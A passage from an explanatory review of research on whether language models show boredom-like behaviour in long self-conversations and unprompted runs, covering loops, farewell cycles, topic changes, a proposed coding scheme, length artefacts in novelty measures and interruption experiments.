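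The models returned to earlier versions even though they received only the latest text at each step. Suppose a model's most likely paraphrase of sentence A is sentence B. A is also a valid paraphrase of B, and if it is the most likely one, the text alternates between the two. Consistent with this explanation, as the rounds went on, each version became easier to predict from the one before it, and the earlier version became easier to predict from the later one. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the previous two versions and asked for something different from both, it moved to a cycle of three.

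Other reversible tasks gave similar results. Translating a paragraph back and forth between two languages gave a periodicity of 0.87, and switching between informal and formal style gave 0.65. The cycle persisted when four different models took turns, so it isn't specific to one model.

The software made cycles more likely by generating ten candidates at every step and passing on the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, also found that cycles are not inevitable. When they repeatedly rephrased text or put it through round-trip translation, it sometimes settled into a small set of recurring sentences, and sometimes new sentences kept appearing until the experiment ended.

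These results apply only in part to free-running transcripts. Paraphrasing requires the meaning to stay the same, so the absence of new ideas is expected. A model with no task is free to introduce a new subject, and it usually has more than one earlier turn in its context. The cycles do show that the ABAB pattern occurs in practice. A model told to reword its last output has to change something, and the easiest change may be to return to the version before that.

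### Repetition under the name of boredom

In a December 2025 post, Strix, an AI agent, described smaller and less controlled experiments that explicitly concern boredom. Both the account of the experiments and their interpretation therefore come from a language model. In the post, "boredom" means the repetition itself, not the urge to do something else.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini received an open-ended prompt to follow its curiosity, then ran for 30 iterations with no other input. The software compared the words in each output with those in the previous one, weighting distinctive words more heavily than common ones. By this measure, 47% of the transcript counted as collapsed. The model kept offering to explore topics but never started on any of them.

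Adding an identity description, with values, a purpose and a communication style, lowered the figure to 34%. According to Strix, this had a larger effect than adding the time of day or descriptions of sounds and weather, and the model began to make decisions and pursue ideas. The post does not give the number of runs for either condition. If each figure came from one run of 30 outputs, the difference between them would be about four outputs.

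A follow-up experiment makes the benefit of an identity look even less certain. One version used 651 lines of memory from an existing agent, and another used a made-up four-line persona. Both had collapse rates of about 47% to 49%, no better than the original prompt without an identity. Strix concludes that an identity affects where a model ends up but does not stop it from collapsing. The claim about where models end up rests on a reading of the transcripts, in which they drifted into different kinds of philosophy. The collapse rates fit the claim that an identity does not prevent collapse, but if that claim is right, the earlier drop to 34% may have been chance or a peculiarity of one prompt.

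The post also argues that mixture-of-experts models resist collapse. Such a model contains many subnetworks and uses only some for each token, while a dense model uses all its parameters. The main comparison has three models.

| Model | Type | Total parameters | Used per token | Similarity to previous output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dense | 3 billion | 3 billion | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Dense | 32 billion | 32 billion | 0.89 |
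| Qwen3-Next 80B | Mixture of experts | 80 billion | 3 billion | 0.24 |

The 32-billion-parameter model, which Strix presents as a control for size, is less than half as large as the mixture-of-experts model, and the two also differ in their training. The DeepSeek model ended up converting hours to minutes and minutes to seconds, like a homework exercise. This might reflect its training on reasoning problems more than its architecture. A fair test would compare dense and mixture-of-experts models of similar size, trained on the same data, over many runs.

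Strix also acknowledges that word overlap misses ideas repeated in different words. Kong and colleagues found this kind of repetition alongside a growing vocabulary. DeepSeek-V3, one of the five models in their long runs, is a mixture-of-experts model.

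## Do models change the subject or try to stop?

Falling novelty may show that little is left to say on a subject, but boredom in Elpidorou's sense also requires a push to do something else. In a transcript, that push could appear as a change of subject, a proposal to end the conversation or a complaint about going in circles. Recent models do all three, but it is much harder to tell whether they do so because little is left to say, since most of the evidence consists of final states and single transcripts.

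### How 200 conversations end

The largest set of runs appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April. For each model tested, Anthropic ran 200 conversations between two copies of the same model, opening them with different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". It then classified the conversations by main topic and final state. The two approximate figures in this table are read from the card's *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* bar charts, and a dash means neither source gives a number or category.

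| Model | Most common topic | Share | End state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | – | All-caps affirmations, infinity symbols, celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% | Emoji exchanges | about 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | Single emoji | 66% |
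| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange | 46% | Single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude | 55% |

The topic shares show where conversations tend to go, but not how often they change subject. A large share also doesn't imply a strong preference. The essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* points out that tiny biases accumulate when two copies of a model talk to each other. Suppose a conversation has a 5% chance per turn of moving to consciousness and a 1% chance of leaving it. After 30 turns, about 70% of conversations would be about consciousness, close to the figure for Sonnet 4. Consciousness dominates fewer than 5% of conversations in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the bias depends on the model and not just the set-up.

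The 55% for Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a model tries to stop. With 200 conversations, chance could shift it by about seven percentage points either way. But it measures how conversations end, and a conversation that ends in single emoji may also have contained attempts to stop. The categories overlap in the card's sample transcript from Mythos Preview. The two copies discuss their uncertainty about their own experience, write a sonnet about it and thank each other. One then promises to let the next symbol be the last word, the other thanks it, and a turtle emoji follows.

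Anthropic also reports that some conversations begin with a small task or question that the copies have invented, but this structure fades within a few turns. The copies then tend either to signal a desire to end the exchange or to drift into loops. If fading interest led them to look for something better, we'd expect them to invent a second task at this point, but Anthropic doesn't describe one. Anthropic says it analysed how long the substantive part lasted but gives no figures.

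Emoji counts are a poor measure of withdrawal. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, or about 44 per turn, many in long celebratory messages. Sonnet 4.6 often sent a single emoji as its whole message. Counting the words in each turn, excluding emoji, would distinguish the two cases.

Later cards offer no comparison, since neither Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nor its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists a section on self-conversations. Under its analyses of model internals, the June card does list a section on internal motivations for stopping tasks early.

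### A user who only says "hi"

In Anthropic's other relevant experiment, a user sends the word "hi" over and over, which is closer to a deliberate attempt to bore the model. In one-off trials with older models, Sonnet 3.5 threatened to stop replying and then wrote "[No response]", Opus 4 offered a fun fact for each number, and Opus 4.6 produced musical parodies. Anthropic then tested Mythos Preview on a larger scale, though it doesn't say how many conversations it ran.

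In most of these conversations, the model seemed confused for about seven turns and commented on the pattern. It then settled on something like a serial story, a newsletter or a series of fun facts, and developed it over 50 to 100 turns. In one story, eleven animals from Hi-topia set out to confront a villain named Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually the model's replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi".

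The sequence resembles boredom in that the input is monotonous, the model starts an activity that nobody requested, and it often encourages the user to say something else. Anthropic calls the activity a "self-entertainment strategy".

That name assumes a motive. A model trained to make every reply worthwhile would also have to invent something when the message contains nothing to answer. The stories often reached their climaxes at round numbers, which suggests that their pacing depended at least partly on the number of greetings. The model also frequently invited the user to say "hi" again, which would be odd if it wanted the greetings to stop. Comparing these runs with runs in which the user sends different but equally empty greetings could show whether monotony matters.

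### Agreeing to stop, then carrying on

In the 30-turn Alignment Forum runs, many conversations turned to saying goodbye and stayed on it. One model spent 30% to 50% of its turns on goodbyes. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 sent each other empty messages, one remarked that exchanging silence was the same loop in its final form. The other agreed, and they said goodbye again.

A conversation between Claude Sonnet and Grok took a similar course. They invented a colour, then a covenant and a ritual to honour it. Sonnet observed that they were "iterating on our own outputs" and suggested ending the conversation. Grok agreed, and the two began exchanging the same few symbols. Sonnet's description was accurate, but neither model introduced a new subject afterwards.

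Not every model winds down like this. GPT-5.2 tended to design plans and frameworks and then refine them through numbered versions. Runs from different training stages of the open model OLMo suggest that quiet endings come partly from training. At one stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, all five runs ended up repeating the same two messages word for word. Early in the later reinforcement learning stage, the runs included discussions of physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five had turned into brief meditative exchanges about listening and waiting. The starting prompts were the same throughout, so they alone can't explain the change. There were only five runs at each stage, so the exact proportions aren't very reliable.

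Henry Zhang's *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes a weekend of similar experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Zhang gives no counts, but the transcripts show the models winding down in different ways. Sonnet 4.5 went from paragraphs to single words, then to thumbs-up emoji, and finally to "[No response]". Opus 4.6 ended up sending invisible characters. Sonnet 4 spent dozens of turns repeating, in nearly the same words, that it had no new questions and that it would leave it there.

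Opus 4.6 took longer to reach this state. In one run, the two copies spent more than twenty exchanges debating whether a hot dog is a sandwich. In another, they traded fun facts about octopuses, honey and lobsters. Both followed an argument over which copy was the real Claude, so the models did leave an unproductive subject for a more productive one. But Zhang reports that even these conversations always ended in a goodbye loop.

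Zhang concludes that the models' compulsion to respond is stronger than their stated intention to stop. The transcripts can't show this, because the software requested another message no matter how the last one ended. In some runs, Zhang gave the models tools for ending the conversation, but the tool descriptions forbade using them or threatened harm, so a model's failure to use them doesn't show that it preferred to stay.

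### The switch at message eight

The LessWrong post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* gives the most detailed example of a model breaking out of a pattern, in a conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system prompt told the copies they could talk about whatever they found interesting, and the first message was a single dot. For seven messages, they discussed what it is like to be a language model. In message eight, one copy wrote that there was "something almost too comfortable" about the exchange and proposed writing a story. They wrote it over the next six messages, thanked each other and finished by exchanging dots.

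The post's author regenerated message eight to see whether the switch would happen again. With extended reasoning, where the model writes out its thoughts before answering, both new versions led to a joint creative project. In one, the model wrote that there was probably a point where the current discussion "stops yielding new information". Without extended reasoning, two of three attempts turned to storytelling, but a few messages later. The third stayed on the topic of consciousness and then wound down.

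Five of the six versions turned to a creative project, and in at least one the model gave diminishing returns as a reason. This is close to the sequence the functional theory predicts. But all six versions branch from a single run and share its first seven messages.

Those seven messages also contain material that could have prompted the switch. The second message lists storytelling among several things the copies might do, and the third mentions building a world, so message eight takes up an option already suggested. From message five on, the copies had been looking for verbal habits in each other's writing, so pointing out another pattern continued that game as much as it interrupted it.

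When the author had Kimi K2 write message eight in place of Sonnet 4.5, it also announced that it wanted to break the pattern. The author takes this as a sign that the earlier conversation, not Sonnet 4.5, was the cause. The conversation with Kimi K2 later collapsed too, with the two models sending each other palindromes.

The story was not an entirely new subject either. It follows two AIs trying to recover something they have lost, and the model admits in message eight that this is still "obviously about us". The activity changed much more than the theme, which still fits Elpidorou's account.

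The author and commenters offer several explanations for the switch:

| Explanation | How it would produce a switch | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training against flattery | Two copies that keep affirming each other resemble a flattering assistant, so the model changes course | The reasoning doesn't mention flattery, and the copies remain just as supportive afterwards |
| Training on coding tasks | A model that learns to abandon a failing approach carries the habit over to conversation | Kimi K2 also switched, though it may have had similar training |
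| Awareness of limited context | The model avoids spending its remaining space on repetition | The conversation was only a few pages long at message eight |
| Boredom | The model loses interest when it can predict where the conversation is going | Nobody measured how predictable the conversation was |

The coding explanation is compatible with boredom in the functional sense. Suppose training taught a model to notice when an activity no longer produces anything and to try something else, and that this habit carried over to conversation. The habit would then fill much of the role that Elpidorou describes, whatever its origin. To distinguish it from a stock move, we'd need to check whether it appears more often when the conversation has become repetitive. Token entropy could help, because if the boredom explanation is right, switches should follow stretches that the model could easily predict.

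### Projects, self-study and outside replies

Agents working alone behave differently from pairs in conversation, perhaps because they have no partner to say goodbye to. Szeider found three patterns, each strongly associated with particular models. Each row shows one model's three runs.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
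| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A change of subject can mean different things. In ten cycles, an Opus 4.1 agent went from the Ship of Theseus to Conway's Game of Life, Gödel's theorems, a theory of consciousness, chaos theory and the sensory worlds of animals. A topic counter would record many shifts, but the agent used every subject to explore the same question about its own nature. A Gemini agent kept to one question for several cycles. It incorrectly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, then revised the experiment to predict only the type of action. That looks like sustained engagement, even though the agent changed its method.

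Some of the shifts also had outside causes. The Opus agent turned from analogies to scientific theories after the operator challenged its use of Gödel. Later, the operator's remark about being mortal led it to reflect on finite games. Over ten cycles, Opus agents sent the operator an average of 7.7 messages, Sonnet agents 8.3, and o3 agents 0.7. Since each message could get a reply, many of the Claude runs received new input in most cycles. A count of spontaneous subject changes should exclude shifts that follow an operator reply.

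Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or wrote negatively about its tools or its existence in cycles. This is evidence against open frustration in these runs, but weaker evidence against boredom, because an agent could leave a subject without complaining. Ten cycles may also be too few for an agent to exhaust a project. Szeider did not count proposals to stop.

### A coding scheme

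To compare these experiments, researchers would need to record the same events in all of them. Five codes cover most of what the transcripts contain. A coder reads each turn and applies every code that fits.

| Code | Apply it when the turn | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Subject change | Takes up a new subject, or a new activity on the old subject (record which) | Random drift, a prompt that asks for exploration, or an option mentioned earlier |
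| Proposal to stop | Suggests ending or asks whether to end | A finished story or project, or a wrong estimate of the space left in the context |
| Farewell | Takes leave of the other side | Imitation of human closings, or politeness towards the other copy's farewell |
| Silence | Has no readable content, only a lone symbol, or a label such as "[No response]" | A set-up without an exit, or a technical fault |
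| Remark about repetition | Describes the exchange as stuck, circular or too comfortable | A trained habit of self-criticism, or a warning from the software |

Under the scheme, message eight of the Sonnet 4.5 conversation counts as both a remark about repetition and a change of activity, and message fifteen counts as a proposal to stop. The copies then say goodbye and fall silent, sending only dots. The proposal to stop came just after they had finished their story and praised its ending, so it looks more like completion than boredom. A single code for "tries to leave" would have grouped it with the switch at message eight, where the model said it was changing activity because it was dissatisfied.

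Some evidence supports the alternative explanation about context. *The model that learned to worry* describes a model that ended tasks early because it underestimated how many tokens it had left. The behaviour disappeared when its users enabled a million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. A model's proposal to stop can therefore depend on how much context it appears to have left, regardless of how interesting the subject is.

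Farewells are even weaker evidence. Human conversations usually end with several rounds of thanks and goodbyes, so a model that has learned from them will tend to answer one farewell with another. If the software keeps the conversation going, one farewell can lead to dozens more. An unbroken series should therefore count as one event, with its length recorded separately. It also matters which copy started the series, since the other may only be replying.

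A model's remarks about repetition are useful because we can check them against the text. If the model makes them as often in varied stretches as in repetitive ones, they are probably a habit of style. Remarks that follow a drop in novelty would be better evidence that something in the model responds to the drop. Coders should mark remarks that the software prompted, as Szeider's similarity warnings could have done.

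The turns after a remark matter as much as the remark itself. An accurate remark led to repeated symbols in the Sonnet and Grok conversation, but to six messages of new material in the Sonnet 4.5 conversation. Scoring the novelty of the five turns before and five turns after each event would show which outcome is typical. Researchers should report the share of runs in which each event occurs and the turn where it first appears, so that one long loop doesn't dominate the total.

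At least two people should code a sample without knowing which model wrote it. Language models could code the rest, but only where they agree with the human coders. When Szeider had six models rate the same agent histories for signs of experience, their ratings correlated at only 0.23, and the same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9. Coders are more likely to agree on whether a turn proposes to stop than on whether the model is bored.

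## What does a growing context do to the measures?

A transcript gets longer with every turn, which affects the measures in two ways. Many scores depend on the amount of text measured, so they change even when the model's behaviour stays the same. The model may also behave differently once its context contains thousands of tokens of its own writing. Either effect can make a novelty curve fall, but only the second is a change in the model's behaviour.

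### Scores that move with length

Suppose a text draws its words at random from a list of 1,000 equally common words. This process never changes, but distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls from 0.95 after 100 words to 0.63 after 1,000 and 0.10 after 10,000. If distinct-1 were recalculated for the whole transcript after every turn, this fall would look like a steady loss of variety.

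Length can also make rare words seem to disappear. Kong and colleagues took the most frequent and the rarest words in the first four blocks of 200-round runs and tracked how long they kept appearing. In the last block, 92% of the frequent words still appeared, compared with 17% of the rare ones. They interpret this as a progressive loss of rarer vocabulary, but a gap of roughly this size would appear even if the vocabulary never changed. A word that occurs once in the first four blocks, and continues at that rate, has only about a 22% chance of appearing in the last block.

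Larger blocks also look more alike. Treat each turn's embedding as the sum of two arrows of length 1, one that all turns share and one that is random and different for each turn. In a space with many dimensions, random arrows are almost at right angles to everything else. The dot product of two turns is therefore about 1, which comes entirely from the shared arrow. Each turn has a squared length of about 2, so the cosine is 1/2. If we average m turns into a block, the shared part stays the same, but the random parts partly cancel and their squared length shrinks to 1/m:

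similarity of two blocks of m turns = 1 / (1 + 1/m) = m / (m + 1)

This gives 0.50 for single turns, 0.91 for blocks of ten and 0.99 for blocks of 70. A study that compares single turns in one model with ten-turn blocks in another would find a large difference even if the models behaved identically.

The same reasoning applies to the distance from start of 0.192 that Kong and colleagues found with blocks of about 70 messages. If the messages in a run varied around one unchanging subject as much as messages on the same topic usually do, two such blocks would be only about 0.01 apart. Even if they varied as much as messages on different topics do on average, the blocks would be only about 0.03 apart. The runs therefore probably moved away from their start, and by more than a comparison with single messages suggests. The estimate is rough, because neighbouring messages are not independent and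 the software embedded long chunks of text instead of averaging separate messages.

Length matters in real comparisons too. Kong and colleagues measured how far later messages were from the first one, both in model transcripts and in 2,000 Reddit discussions. On average, the model messages stayed closer to the first message by 0.327. The two sources differ a lot in message length, and correcting for this reduced the gap to 0.250 or 0.209, depending on the formula. In a second comparison, models discussed the same opening questions as six Reddit threads, and the researchers cut all the text into windows of 200 tokens. The gap fell to 0.140, although the matched questions may account for some of the drop.

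### Blocks of equal size

The solution is to compare blocks with the same number of tokens. We join the turns of a run in order, cut the text into blocks of, say, 200 tokens, and discard the incomplete block at the end. We should use the same tokenizer for all text, because different models split words differently. Each comparison should also use the same number of blocks.

Another check is to correct for length. Kong and colleagues reported that the effective number of topics fell between early and late blocks. Early blocks averaged 4,022 counted words and late ones 3,693, and the decline remained after the researchers corrected for this difference.

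Dividing a transcript into blocks of equal token count can hide withdrawal. A 200-token block may hold one long turn early in a run and a hundred single-emoji turns later. A curve based on blocks won't show that the turns have shrunk, so turn length needs a separate curve.

Scores that compare each block with everything before it still trend downward, even with equal blocks. If each unrelated earlier block has a 1% chance of resembling a new block, the new block has about a 10% chance of matching at least one of ten earlier blocks and a 63% chance of matching at least one of a hundred. Comparing each block with a fixed number of randomly chosen earlier blocks removes this trend but will miss some real repeats.

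### Does a longer context keep a model on topic?

Once the blocks are equal, any remaining change may come from the model. In *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) asked when a model leaves the topic of its input. They analysed a model with a single attention layer, which weights earlier tokens and combines them to predict the next one. Large models have dozens of these layers, but a model with one is simple enough for proofs.

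One paper defines a topic as a set of rankings, one for each possible last token, that specify which tokens in the input take priority as the next token. It compares a model trained only on topic A with one trained on topics A and B, giving both a sequence from topic A. The second model counts as changing topic if its most probable next tokens don't include the ones the first model would choose. If they include those tokens along with others, the case counts as ambiguous.

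Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez prove that a topic change requires some lower-priority token to occur more often in the input than any of the top-priority tokens. Counts matter because the weights of repeated tokens add up. Suppose token P occurs once with a weight of 4, and token Q occurs three times with a weight of 1 each. P has the larger total weight, 4 to 3. If training on the second topic reduces P's weight to 2, Q has the larger total, 3 to 2. Q outnumbers P in both cases but has the larger total only in the second, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

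Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez's result about length follows from the law of large numbers. They assume that input tokens are drawn independently at random, and that each top-priority token is more likely to be drawn than any lower-priority one. In a short input, a lower-priority token can outnumber a top-priority one by chance. If top-priority token P has a 60% chance at each draw and lower-priority token Q has 40%, Q outnumbers P in about 32% of sequences of five tokens, but in only about 2% of sequences of 101. As the input grows without limit, the probability of a topic change approaches zero. In their simulations, which used a vocabulary of ten tokens, topic changes became rarer as inputs grew from 4 to 512 tokens.

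Free-running transcripts can violate both assumptions. Each token depends on the ones before it, and a loop can fill the context with tokens that initially had low priority. A longer context would then make the necessary condition more likely to hold, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the model will stay on topic.

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez also tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model the opening words of a scientific abstract twice, once with excerpts from the same paper and once with excerpts from that paper and another one. The two continuations became more similar as the opening grew from 10 to 150 words. A further test with up to 1,210 words gave similar results.

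This suggests that a longer prompt makes a model less easily distracted by a second document. It doesn't show that a model stays longer on a subject of its own choosing, because no model had to build on its earlier output. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez leave longer contexts and model-written text to future work. They also expect people, unlike models, to let their thoughts wander more in long conversations, but they did not test people.

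If a growing context makes models stick to their subjects, the leaving hazard would fall over a run, which could hide a rise in the hazard within each topic. Comparing topics of the same age that began early and late in a run would help separate the two effects.

### Attention heads that copy

One reason a model might stick to old material is that parts of it specialize in copying. An attention layer consists of many units called heads. Some of these, called induction heads, respond to earlier occurrences of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. If "keeper" has usually followed "lighthouse", they raise the probability of "keeper" the next time "lighthouse" appears.

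Kong and colleagues identified these heads in Llama 3 8B by giving it random token sequences that repeated once, so that the model could predict the second half only by copying. They then ran finished transcripts through the model and examined 759 cases in which a token had appeared before with more than one continuation. The four strongest heads gave 0.214 of their attention to positions with the most common continuation and 0.129 to comparable positions with a different one. The most common continuation was the model's top prediction in 61% of cases, and its average advantage over the alternatives corresponds to being about 50 times as probable. The heads' bias toward it also grew slightly over the transcript (p = 0.038).

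These results fit the idea that repetition reinforces itself, but they don't show that induction heads make runs settle, because any good predictor would favour the most common continuation. The researchers looked for repeated tokens within single rounds, so the results provide little evidence about copying from hundreds of rounds earlier. A direct test would be to switch off the heads while the model writes and check whether the text becomes more varied.

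### When old text leaves the context

Kong and colleagues switched off GPT-4-mini's searchable long-term memory for three runs of 200 rounds, though the model could still see the most recent rounds. Vocabulary increased, but separate runs became more alike, with the distance between them falling by 0.178. Distance from start also fell, though less clearly. If old text limited how far a run moves, removing it should have increased that distance. One possible explanation is that the long-term memory holds what is particular to each run, and without it the model produces more typical text.

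In another experiment, the memory stayed on but returned a more varied selection. The software reserved space for older rounds, removed near-duplicates and temporarily blocked any memory it had used twice in a row. This added variety in the context did not reliably make the text more varied. None of the four models moved reliably further from its start, and for two of them separate runs became more alike.

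Simpler software deletes the oldest turns when the context window is full. A model may then return to an old subject with no record of having discussed it. Suppose the window holds 20 turns and a run comes back to lighthouses after 30. This is a return relative to the whole run, but a new topic relative to what the model could see. Even a model with a strong tendency to seek new subjects could cycle through the same ones indefinitely. Novelty is therefore worth scoring twice, against the full run and against the visible context. This requires the software to record what the model saw at each turn.

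Summarizing old turns keeps their subject in the context but removes most of their original wording, so we'd expect less exact repetition but perhaps longer stays on each topic. A summary is also new text, so adding one may make several measures jump at once. To test whether apparent topic shifts are side effects of summarizing, researchers can summarize at different turns in different runs and see whether the shifts move with the summaries.

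### Interrupting a run with a new subject

*Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how earlier text affects a run. In each run, a base model continued a single opening sentence, such as a line about a town with two clocks, for 4,500 tokens. The software blocked the end-of-text token in nearly all conditions, so the model couldn't stop. Each condition used the same ten opening sentences, with one run per sentence. The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

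Without intervention, the model usually got stuck within a few hundred tokens. One run repeated "Highly recommended" for about two thousand tokens, and others turned into a table of numbers or the answer key to an English exam. Ono Filho tried a repetition penalty, which makes recently used tokens less probable, and then added interruptions. At regular intervals, the software inserted one of four stock openings, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," as ordinary document text, and the model continued from there.

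Claude Opus 5 judged passages of 96 tokens, scoring each from 0 to 10 for surprise, connection and coherence. Connection meant bringing together distant parts of the earlier text, or something old with something new, in a way that makes sense. The judge could read the 600 tokens before each passage. In interrupted runs, the main passages began 32 tokens after an inserted opening, so the judge did not score the inserted words.

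| Condition | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Repetition penalty only | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Penalty, paragraph break every 300 tokens | 1.47 | 0.97 | 4.50 |
| Penalty, new subject every 300 tokens | 2.90 | 2.40 | 6.40 |
| Penalty, new subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |

The paragraph breaks made little difference, so the gain seems to come from the new subject rather than the break. Repeating the opening sentence, or a passage from earlier in the run, was no better than leaving the run uninterrupted. The effect of a new subject faded. With 900 tokens between interruptions, surprise was 3.18 shortly after each one and 2.00 about 750 tokens later, not far above the 1.60 for the penalty alone.

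Kong and colleagues also found that adding unrelated passages to GPT-4-mini's prompts every 30 rounds had only a temporary effect. Their passages never entered the stored history, whereas Ono Filho's inserted openings remained in the context.

### Replay and the judge's limited view

The scores for the interrupted runs were partly an artefact. The four openings came in a fixed order, and the model often copied what it had written after the same opening last time. Ono Filho counted a passage as replay if at least half of its 12-token sequences had already appeared in the run.

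| Tokens between interruptions | Passages that were replay | Replay from outside the judge's view |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 72% | 12% |
| 300 | 65% | 62% |
| 600 | 38% | 35% |
| 900 | 12% | 12% |

Both columns show shares of all scored passages. With interruptions every 150 tokens, the same opening returned after about 600 tokens, so the earlier version was usually still in the judge's view. With interruptions every 300 tokens, the opening returned after about 1,200 tokens, and the earlier version was no longer in the judge's view.

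Ono Filho then removed the replayed passages and compared the runs with interruptions every 150 tokens to those with the penalty alone. The gain in connection fell from 2.37 points to 0.71, and the gain in surprise fell from 1.42 to 1.19. Both gains were still statistically significant, but only about 17 of the 60 scored passages from the interrupted runs remained, fewer than two per run on average.

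The limited text shown to the judge explains only part of the inflated connection score. At 150 tokens, when that text included most of the sources, the judge gave replayed passages an average of 4.28 for connection, compared with 2.03 for fresh ones. At 300 tokens, when most of the sources were left out, the difference was smaller, at 2.59 to 2.03. A judge that scores links to earlier text may rate copying highly even when it is shown the original.

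Giving a judge more text is therefore not enough. Software should first search the whole run for copied passages, using exact matches and then embeddings, because a 12-token match misses paraphrases. The judge's prompt could then include the new passage, the closest earlier ones, and an instruction to treat copying as repetition.

An earlier version of the analysis had another fault. The scored passages could include the openings the experimenter had inserted, so the judge's scores counted the experimenter's words as the model's. In runs with interruptions every 300 tokens, average surprise was 4.01 with those passages and 2.90 with passages that excluded the openings.

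Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a single judge. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, ranked the conditions similarly. Three human readers rated 63 passages from the earlier analysis, and their average ratings for surprise had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the judge's. The readers did not rate connection, the score that replay distorted most.

Ono Filho also repeated part of the experiment with ten new opening sentences, after writing down the predictions. Interruptions every 300 tokens raised surprise by 1.48 points over the penalty alone, or by 0.82 without replay. On fresh passages, however, they were not significantly better than paragraph breaks. The overall benefit is therefore well supported, but it is less certain that it comes specifically from the new subject.

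### Keeping the context or clearing it

In one condition, the software cleared the context at each interruption and kept only the first sentence of the run and the new opening. The model could no longer copy its earlier text, and no passage counted as replay. With interruptions every 300 tokens, surprise was 3.75 when the context was cleared, compared with 2.90 when it was kept. Connection was 3.30 compared with 2.40, and removing replayed passages widened this difference. In the repeat experiment, surprise was also higher with a cleared context (4.08 compared with 2.83).

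A passage scores higher for connection when the text it should connect to is outside the model's context. Ono Filho suggests that the model kept returning to the opening sentence, which was still in its context, and that the judge counted these returns as connections. A high score here may therefore mean that the text is several short stories with the same beginning.

The advantage of clearing the context depended on the model and the kind of text. With the base model OLMo-2-13B, connection was higher when the context was kept (3.54 compared with 2.90), although surprise was still lower. When the runs began with expository sentences instead of stories, the two conditions scored almost the same. Clearing the whole context is also more drastic than ordinary truncation, which keeps the most recent turns.

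In early trials for the study, with about 3,000 tokens of boilerplate in the context, the text returned to boilerplate within about 20 tokens of an inserted opening on a new subject. The new subject lasted only when the software rebuilt the context from the first sentence, some selected passages and the last 200 tokens, which is closer to truncation. The trials were exploratory, but they suggest that the amount of old text can determine whether a topic shift lasts.

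The results looked different when the judge read whole runs, with the inserted openings removed. Runs with interruptions every 150 tokens and an uncleared context scored 0.10 for surprise, compared with 1.40 for the penalty alone. Their individual passages had scored higher, but the runs as a whole kept starting over and repeating themselves. Runs with a cleared context scored highest for surprise, at 2.50, although no condition scored above 2.5 on any of the four whole-run measures. Studies that score only short passages can therefore miss a loop that is obvious in the whole transcript.

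A programming task measured variety without a judge. The model wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible, and a program tested each rule. This time the software interrupted the model with 15 different prompts asking for a new approach, to avoid the copying that a short rotation had caused. Runs produced an average of 1.8 different working rules without interruptions, 5.1 with them, and 6.6 when the context was also cleared. Interruptions improved the best rule only when the context was cleared, and then only slightly.

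In all these conditions, the new subjects came from the experimenter. Ono Filho also tested a version in which the main model could end its document and start another by producing an end-of-text token. Coherence rose from 4.40 to 5.65, but surprise stayed about the same, at 1.52 compared with 1.60. If the model had been leaving exhausted subjects for more productive ones, we'd expect surprise to rise too. This is only weak evidence against boredom, because a base model may produce an end-of-text token where similar documents in its training data tend to end.

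## How much do sampling settings and prompt wording matter?

The experimenter chooses the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token, and the wording of the prompt. Either choice can make a model loop, drift between topics or become incoherent. Some settings produce the pattern that the functional theory predicts for boredom, even if the model has nothing like boredom.

### Temperature and truncation

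A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software divides these scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(w) / T), summed over all tokens w

Here z(v) is the logit of token v. Suppose only four words could follow "The keeper lit the", with logits of 3 for "lamp", 2 for "fire", 1 for "pipe" and −1 for "violin".

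| Temperature | lamp | fire | pipe | violin | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.03% | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 65.7% | 24.2% | 8.9% | 1.2% | 1.28 bits |
| 2 | 47.4% | 28.7% | 17.4% | 6.4% | 1.72 bits |

Temperature never changes how the model ranks possible next tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the top one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halves token entropy even though the logits stay the same, so entropy curves from runs at different temperatures are comparable only if we calculate them all at one temperature.

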